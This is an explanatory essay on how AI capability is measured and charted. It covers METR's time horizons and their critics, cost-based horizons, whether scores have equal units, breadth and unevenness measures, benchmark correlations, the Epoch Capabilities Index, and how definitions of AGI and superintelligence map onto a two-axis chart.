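METR's chart of horizons against release dates became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress, and it has drawn much criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or endanger people. He objects, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR itself had said. Because a computer scores them, they leave little room for judgement. None involves working with or against other agents, and few require care with a limited resource or penalize mistakes.

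Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, with no sign of a plateau on the messy half. This answers the objection fairly well for the trend but less well for the level, and even the messier half of METR's tasks is tidier than most jobs. Company data on real research work also suggest caution, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its agents on tasks of just two to four hours.

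Witkin also complains that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The choice of people does affect these times. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the code's maintainers, who already knew where to look. If the same ratio held for the November tasks, a job that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

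In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much errors in the human times could change the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR's method also leaves out failed human attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper. Counting the failures makes the tasks look harder, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

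The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that makes all the human times three times too long also makes every model's horizon three times too long, so the growth from one model to the next is unchanged. This reasoning fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

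Witkin is right that a horizon of 27 hours does not mean "AI can do three days of my job". His criticism is a weaker objection to the claim that one model is well ahead of another at checkable software work, because both models are tested on the same tasks and compared with the same human times.

### Running out of hard tasks

The error ranges in the table get very wide towards the bottom. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. When an agent solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on only a handful of results, and one more success or failure among them can move it by many hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR described Claude Mythos Preview's estimate as being at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

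Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR had done so for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated how long people would take on the rest.

The METR researcher who wrote the March 2026 post doubted that her colleagues could build similar tasks fast enough to keep up. She also thought it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. METR reported 27 hours in November, so she was right about the agents, but only narrowly. The new tasks suggest she was a little too pessimistic about how fast her colleagues could build them.

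The length of the test set is one source of trouble, and another is that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's measured level. Lewis reports that editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every short task it had failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops through 50% at a shorter task length.

### Cost instead of time

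METR has also proposed a unit based on money, the *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Smaller budgets are better spent on the AI and larger ones on the person.

Suppose a person needs $2,500 for every 1% by which they speed up a program. An AI achieves the first 1% for $500 but can't speed the program up further at any budget. At $1,000, the AI is ahead, with 1% against the person's 0.4%. The two are level at $2,500, which is the AI's expenditure horizon, and the person is ahead at any larger budget.

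METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR says this figure is very uncertain.

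Six AI models then worked on an already well-optimized version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

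An expenditure horizon counts partial improvement, whereas a time horizon needs a pass or a fail. It also includes the cost of experiments, which can be a large part of AI research. But it mixes ability with prices. It usually rises if the AI's running costs halve or people's wages go up, even though the model is no better at the work. That is a drawback for a chart of what AI could do if somebody paid for it, but probably an advantage for predicting when companies will hand work over to AI.

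### No equal units

Lewis's main objection, which applies to all of these measures, is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps or a true zero. Saying that one model was a bigger advance than another, or that progress is speeding up, requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". Saying "twice as capable" also requires a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

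He separates two steps that people often treat as one. The first is inferring from a score how much someone has of what the test measures, and the second is inferring from that how much they have of what we care about. The size of a gap in scores tells us the size of the gap we care about only if both steps are almost exact. If I get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and you get 4, I am probably better at maths, but that doesn't make me 50% better. A footballer's sprint time can be measured well in seconds, but it is only loosely related to how good a footballer he is.

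Time horizons seem to be an exception, because hours have equal units and a true zero. Lewis replies that in METR's data, each extra 6 percentage points in the share of tasks a model solves goes with roughly one doubling of its horizon. A model that solves 70% of the tasks therefore has about ten times the horizon of one that solves 50%. Progress looks like a fairly straight line with a bend in 2024 when plotted as the share of tasks solved, but the same results shoot upwards when plotted as the horizon in hours.

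He suspects that task length grows exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder, so even a steady gain in AI ability would produce that curve. His figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If hours were the true measure of capability, the 426-minute gain between the two versions would be a greater advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5.

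One could remove this result by taking the logarithm of the horizon, but that requires a reason to believe the logarithm is the true scale. Physicists had a similar problem with early thermometers, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. They needed a theory of heat to decide which readings to trust, but there is no such theory for AI ability yet. Indices that combine many benchmarks into one number have the same problem, because their statistical model assumes the size of each unit.

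The bend in 2024 may also be partly an artefact. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, and its longer ones are chains of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the chain 61% of the time. An improvement of half a percentage point on single steps therefore adds 24 points on the chain, so scores should climb faster once models have mastered the short tasks, even if the models are improving at a constant rate. Lewis offers this only as a possible explanation.

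The link between horizons and useful work seems loose. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software developers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Lewis grants that hours matter a little in themselves, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But he thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI as a whole, mainly because people already know why they care about wages and unemployment.

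If Lewis is right, scores mostly rank systems. They can still show that one model is better than another at a given task, or that a system meets a fixed bar, such as the median skilled adult. A forecast that METR's measured horizon will reach 167 hours by a certain date also still makes sense, because it is a claim about hours on a set of tasks. Lewis allows that people can roughly order some gaps, as when they judge that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. But scores would not justify claims that AI is "twice as capable" or that capability itself is accelerating.

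The average that Vaintrob wanted on her horizontal axis is also unreliable if scores only rank systems, because rescaling the scores can change which system has the higher average. Suppose system A scores 30 and 90 on two tests and system B scores 55 and 60. A has the higher average, 60 against 57.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps the order on each test the same but gives B the higher average, 7.6 against 7.5.

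Counting the tasks on which a system reaches a threshold avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale changes the threshold along with the scores. If the passing score is 50, A passes one test and B passes two, and taking square roots of the scores and the threshold doesn't change those counts. The horizontal axis can then show a series of thresholds, from the level of an untrained person to that of the best expert, as long as readers don't treat the distances between them as meaningful.

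## Summarising breadth when abilities are uneven

The breadth of a system with uneven abilities depends on the level chosen, because the system passes fewer tasks as the passing score rises. The system therefore appears as a curve on a two-axis chart, and a single point omits most of that curve.

*A Definition of AGI* scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 on each of its ten broad abilities. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the scores make a convenient worked example.

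| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

### Breadth at every bar

With a passing score, or bar, of 5, GPT-4 passes two of the ten abilities and GPT-5 passes five, so their breadths are 20% and 50%. With a bar of 9, GPT-4 passes none and GPT-5 passes three. The full count looks like this:

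| Bar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 passes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each row forms a staircase that falls from left to right when the bar is plotted on the horizontal axis and the share of abilities passed on the vertical. GPT-5's staircase is higher at every bar, so GPT-5 is the broader model at every level. Two staircases can also cross. An imaginary system that scored 6 on everything would pass all ten abilities at a bar of 5, twice as many as GPT-5, but none at a bar of 7, where GPT-5 passes four. Which of those two is broader depends on the level chosen.

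The staircase shows several familiar summaries of a system's scores. The weakest score is the highest bar at which the system still passes everything, which is 0 for both models. The Levels of AGI grid rates a system by the level it reaches on "most" tasks, which is the last bar before the staircase drops below a chosen horizontal line. If "most" means eight in ten, GPT-5 reaches 4 and GPT-4 reaches 0. The counts in each row add up to 27 for GPT-4 and 57 for GPT-5, which are also their average scores as percentages. The average is the area under the staircase, so two very different staircases can have the same average.

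Each score in this example is a total over narrower tests, so it is not quite a level in the sense of the horizontal axis. GPT-5 got 6 for auditory processing because it transcribed speech perfectly and spoke fairly well, but it scored nothing on rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it is six-tenths of the way to a well-educated adult at everything to do with sound.

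*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the scores for all 47 of these narrower abilities. GPT-5 has full marks on 21, zero on 18 and something in between on eight. With the bar at one-tenth of full marks, its breadth is 90% across the ten broad abilities but 62% across the 47 narrow ones. With the bar at full marks, the narrow list gives the higher figure, 45% against 20%. The two lists differ because averaging within each broad ability turns many perfect scores and zeros into middling ones.

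The finer list is probably the better guide to what the model could and couldn't do. But ten of its 47 entries are tests of speed, so a plain count gives speed about a fifth of the weight, twice what it had before. Anyone drawing such a curve has to state which tasks they chose and how finely they divided them.

### How far strengths make up for weaknesses

*A Definition of AGI* calls its average the AGI Score and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. An average allows a point gained on any ability to make up for a point lost on any other. The paper warns against relying on the average, because a system could score 90% by being perfect at nine abilities but unable to store new memories, a kind of amnesia that would seriously limit its usefulness. It recommends publishing the whole profile of scores.

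The minimum has the opposite fault. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero because neither could store anything in long-term memory, so the minimum shows no progress between them.

Fourati looks for something in between, using a family of averages called generalized means. For scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, the mean with exponent *p* is

M<sub>p</sub> = ( (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n* )<sup>1/p</sup>

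At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores) replaces it. The table shows results for an invented system with two abilities, scored at 90% and 10%, and Fourati's results for the real models.

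| Mean | What it assumes | Scores of 90% and 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | a point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else | 50% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | doubling one score makes up for halving another | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | with two abilities, the result can never reach twice the weaker score | 18% | 0% | 0% |
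| Minimum | nothing makes up for the weakest score | 10% | 0% | 0% |

(Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5's average, one percentage point more than the published table gives.) The harmonic mean gives the average speed of a car journey split into equal distances. A driver who covers half the distance at 90 km/h and half at 10 km/h averages only 18 km/h, because the slow half takes nine times as long as the fast half.

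Fourati's coherence measure averages M<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 about 7% and GPT-5 about 24%. GPT-5's drop from 58% to 24% shows how much of its score depended on its strengths making up for its weaknesses.

The 24% depends heavily on how zeros are handled, though. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. Without that replacement, GPT-5's 16% in the table would be zero. Replacing zeros with one in a hundred instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence measure to about 36%. The difference between none and 1% of human memory storage is unlikely to matter that much.

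Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the published scores, this change adds three points to the ordinary average but raises the coherence measure from 24% to about 54%. The measure would rise by the same amount if the zero had been in an ability that matters much less to most work, such as musical judgement. This weakens the argument that the jump is justified because a model that could learn on the job would be a very different product.

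Very low scores can pull the result down sharply even when none are zero. Fourati applies the same method to 17 benchmarks for models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%, because it had no very low scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have ordinary averages of 58% and 57%, but their harmonic means are 11% and 17%, which reverses their order. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 1.6% and 36.2%. GPT-5.1 would raise its harmonic mean more by matching Claude's 1.6% in mathematics than by matching Claude's 36.2% on screens.

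As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This support is weak because a benchmark's designers can make its scores as low as they like by choosing harder questions. A match between two percentages is therefore little evidence that either is right.

No value of *p* suits every purpose. Being unable to form memories doesn't make a system worse at translating a letter, but it would make the system nearly useless for running a month-long project. For any particular job, a sensible summary is probably close to the system's lowest score among the abilities that job needs.

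### The jaggedness index

Means combine how good a system is with how even it is. Morris and colleagues propose measuring the unevenness alone, which they call jaggedness. They first convert each score into standard deviations from the human average:

z<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the system's score on task *i*, μ<sub>i</sub> is the human average and σ<sub>i</sub> is the human standard deviation. They cut off any result above a limit *C* or below −*C*, with *C* set at 3, say, so that one extreme ability doesn't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across the *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

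J = √( (1/N) Σ (z<sub>i</sub> − z̄)² )

A system that is above or below people by the same amount on every task has an index of 0, so a perfectly smooth system can still be useless.

To illustrate the index, they add a second Google model to their example of a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Puzzles (z) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
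| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better and smoother on these figures, but two tasks are weak evidence because the index is then half the gap between the two results. If we added a third task on which both models were two standard deviations worse than people, the index would rise slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76.

The mathematics contest also has only 15 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro already averaged 14.25 on it. Full marks would be worth 2.50 standard deviations, so the model's mathematics score could barely rise further, while its puzzle score still had plenty of room to improve. Some of the smoothing may come from the contest being too easy.

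The cut-off also means that the index, like percentiles, hides how far a system is ahead of the best people. Morris and colleagues admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile such as the 99.9th. They also argue that extreme abilities can be a warning of danger, so it would make sense to publish the results without the cut-off next to the index.

### Sorting tasks by difficulty

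Unevenness across subjects can mislead if the tasks differ in difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents with the same average score of 0.625 on six tasks. The first does well on easy questions and fails mostly on hard ones. The second misses questions at every difficulty, including every question in one subject. The researchers would call the first agent more general, although the second looks more general because it gets some marks on every task while the first fails two tasks completely.

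Their measure, which treats capability Ψ as the area under the curve of success rate ψ(*h*) against difficulty *h*, needs one more quantity to describe the curve's shape:

M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

M is larger when the agent succeeds on harder problems. The *spread* is then S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three invented agents each solve half of all problems.

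| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only the problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Some simple programs behave a little like the third agent, absurd as it sounds. The letter-series program that beat a person on capability but not on generality could continue difficult series of the kind it was built for, but failed on easy series of other kinds. A language model that wins programming contests but can't reliably count mugs has a similar pattern.

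A system with high generality in this sense is predictable, because if it solves one problem, we can expect it to solve any easier one. METR's success curves use a version of the same idea, plotting success against task length. A steeper curve means the agent is more general on METR's tasks.

Among 496 people who tried a set of mazes, there was no sign of a trade-off between capability and generality (scaled to allow for the range of difficulties). The correlation between the two was 0.03. About 13% of the people did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

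The measure of generality depends heavily on how difficulty is defined. Counting mugs is easy for people, so a model that fails at it loses generality on a human scale of difficulty. If the experimenter instead called a problem hard whenever most models failed it, the same failure would lower the model's generality much less. In a test of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program was the most general.

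This measure can't replace the coverage curve, because a system that fails only on hard problems may still meet a high bar on few tasks.

### Do benchmark scores rise together?

If models that did better at one thing did better at everything, a model's level would determine its breadth. The second axis would then add no information, and there would be no need to describe unevenness.

Scores on different benchmarks rise together quite strongly. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, using scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. (The same model with a different reasoning setting counts as a separate configuration.) Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation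 in scores.

Other studies have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Zhu cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who tested 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews an earlier study of 29 models, in which the average correlation was lower, at 0.56, and the researchers needed three factors to describe the results.

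The number of factors depends partly on the tests included and on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors. Researchers have found one, three and eight in different collections of scores. A collection made up mostly of exams and coding problems will tend to produce one factor, even if a wider collection would produce more.

As in Krakauer's data, the general improvement from older models to newer ones inflates these correlations, but the main factor remains large in both datasets after the effect of release date is removed. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the tests' common variation from 75% to 60%, although the sample was too small to rule out no change. When Krakauer did the same, the main factor's share of all variation fell from 90% to 77%.

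Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the common factor. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing what five tests have in common makes the remainders roughly cancel out, which alone produces an average of about −0.25, so the negative average doesn't show that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together, as did school arithmetic and coding, which hints at two groups of abilities beneath the common factor.

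Zhu tested whether one number is enough by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks modelled on paid work, an index based on the average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, while three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but larger than chance would explain, and a similar gain appeared on most of the other benchmarks. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, the single index predicted better than the three factors, though those methods were less accurate overall.

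A single number accounts for most of the variation in current language models' scores on current tests, but somewhat less of the variation among models released at the same time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI has built an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that people can compare models released too far apart to have useful scores on the same tests (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

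Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to compare the tests. If a model scores 95% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be much harder. A newer model that has taken only the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as an older model that has taken only the easy one. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before including a model, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its position on the scale.

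Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, along with the uncertainty in each. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

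The slope shows how quickly scores on a benchmark change as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, about 145, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on the index for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI.

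An index value therefore implies an expected score on each benchmark. Epoch AI publishes the curves for this conversion, so one could count how many benchmarks a model should pass at any bar. If real models always matched their expected scores, the index would determine the entire coverage curve, and a chart would need only one axis.

Models with similar averages can differ widely on a single ability. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed by about two points in their averages on 17 benchmarks, but by a factor of ten at understanding computer screens. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a higher mathematics index than general index does better at mathematics than its other results would suggest. The cybersecurity index is more useful than the general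 index to someone worried about cyberattacks.

Lewis's objection about unequal units applies to the index as well as to IQ, so a gain from 130 to 140 may not represent the same improvement as a gain from 140 to 150.

### What a common factor can't show

A strong common factor is good evidence that a model that leads on several benchmarks will lead on another of the same kind. It also suggests that language models have tended to gain level and breadth together, moving diagonally up the chart.

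A strong correlation between test scores across models does not show that any of the models is broad. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on mathematics and 5%, 10% and 15% on counting objects. The correlation between the two tests is a perfect 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variation. Yet each model passes only the mathematics test if the pass mark is 50%. Correlations compare models with each other and ignore how high the scores are, so they are unaffected by a weakness that all the models share, such as the zero that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored for memory storage.

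The reverse happened in the maze study, where no single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in people's results, yet some individuals were very general by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure.

A common factor could also be a summary of many overlapping abilities rather than a single ability inside the models. Krakauer draws this distinction from the long dispute over human intelligence, in which some psychologists treat the general factor as a real mental capacity and others treat it as a useful summary. Models' scores could rise together without any shared ability, either because language models learn from much the same text or because their developers compete on much the same benchmarks.

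Finally, these studies cover only general-purpose language models. Stockfish and AlphaFold would not fit the pattern. However strongly abilities correlate among today's chatbots, a developer could train a new model solely to find software flaws and move it far to the right on the chart without moving it up.

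## Where AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence fall

A system's coverage curve shows the share of tasks it passes at each level. An exact definition of AGI would name one level and one share, so it would be a single point on the chart. For example, a definition that required 80% of tasks at the level of the median skilled adult would be a point at that level, four-fifths of the way up. A system would meet the definition if its curve passed through or above that point. Real definitions are vaguer, which is why Vaintrob drew areas instead of points. Most leave the tasks, the share or the comparison group unspecified, and several add a condition other than breadth or level.

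### Nine earlier definitions

Before proposing the Levels of AGI grid, Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. The oldest, Alan Turing's 1950 test, has a person exchange text with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine. Morris and colleagues thought the test mostly showed how easy people are to fool, and language models already pass some versions. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

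The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus required AGI to be as flexible, resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. He suggested five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can learn to do as broad a range of tasks as a human. The other three definitions came from Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, from OpenAI, and from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig.

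The researchers drew six rules from these. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should require both generality and performance. It should cover thinking and learning but not physical tasks, and should count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it. It should rest on tasks that people value in real life, and mark stages of progress instead of one finish line. The first rule excludes Searle's definition and half of Gubrud's. Because deployment is not required, a system that diagnoses patients as well as a doctor has that ability even where the law forbids it to practise.

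Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at the Emerging level of their grid, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Competent, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. "AGI" has therefore meant anything from slightly better than an unskilled person to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Suleyman's placement is doubtful, though, because a program that could only trade shares might pass his test, and that program would belong in the grid's narrow column.

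### From breadth alone to Einstein

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasized breadth more than level. They argued that the language models of the time were already general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they did, the kinds of input they handled, the languages they used, and their ability to learn new tasks from instructions or a few examples. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now known as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

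On the chart, this definition is near the top and well to the left. Its proponents said the models were competent at nearly any information task with a measurable result, but granted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't yet good enough at enough things. The two sides seem to agree on what the models could do but disagree about how capable a model must be to count as AGI.

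Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that by AGI he means a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he has also described a scale with two kinds of AGI. Minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. His test for typical tasks requires more breadth than the Levels of AGI grid. The system must pass all of them, and teams with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching. This moves the definition up the chart, from "most" tasks to nearly all, but not to the right.

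*A Definition of AGI* also requires full breadth at a moderate level. A system must score 100% to count as AGI, but the standard is what well-educated individuals can often do. It isn't their combined knowledge and skills, so a system doesn't have to be a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a composer. The definition is meant to capture "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so even a full score wouldn't directly predict how many jobs AI could take over.

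OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The level is the 50th percentile if this means outperforming the median worker, or the 99th if it means outperforming nearly every worker, which is how Morris and colleagues read it. The breadth depends on whether physical work counts. If 40% of work by value is physical, a system that outperforms people at 80% of the rest covers only 48% of the total and narrowly fails, but it passes easily if only non-physical work counts. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues took as a sign that the company didn't mean to include physical work.

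Neither axis shows whether a system is "highly autonomous". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a second wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but didn't define AGI.

METR's 2025 briefing *AGI* specifies most of the details that the charter omits. It uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months.

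Price is another possible condition. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any price from AI that can do it for what a person would charge. A very expensive system might still cause destruction, but it wouldn't replace many workers. For its surveys of experts, AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

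Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said it must have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". It would have to be able to come up with something like general relativity or, as Picasso did, a new kind of art. It would also need physical skill like that of elite athletes. He thought such a system was five to ten years away. When Kantrowitz suggested that people would call it superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed. He said Einstein came up with general relativity using a human brain, while superintelligence would do things no brain can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

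His argument works for each ability separately. But nobody has been Einstein, Picasso and an elite athlete at once, so a system with the abilities of all three would be broader than any person, even if it were no better than the best person at anything. On the chart, it would be at the top and the right-hand edge of the human range.

### Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition AISafety.info quotes in its glossary. AGI as Hassabis defines it falls short of this if it only equals the best people. At the top level of the Levels of AGI grid, a system must outperform every individual, but not necessarily by much.

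*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough minimum, it must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited because people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them.

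Ten thousand people working for ten years is 100,000 person-years. Percentiles can't express this standard, because they stop at the best individual.

Genewein and colleagues also say that a system at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. METR uses "AGI" to mean something close to this. The areas for AGI and superintelligence overlap on the chart because a system can outdo every individual person through breadth alone.

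### Learning and consciousness

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well a system copes with anything new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to those tasks. ARC Prize, which promotes the puzzles, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

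Learning efficiency is a rate of movement on the chart, so a system's position at one time doesn't show it. Suppose two systems play a new game equally well, but one has practised for ten games and the other for ten million. They have the same level, yet Chollet would rate the quick learner far higher.

One way to chart learning is to record how much practice a system needs on new tasks to reach a set bar, such as the level of the median skilled adult. This is safer than drawing the chart before and after a fixed amount of practice, because distances along the horizontal axis aren't comparable. Learning can also be included in the list of tasks, for example by asking a system to learn an unfamiliar game in an hour. A snapshot then captures some learning, but not whether it lasts. A language model may learn the game from instructions in its input and retain none of it in the next session.

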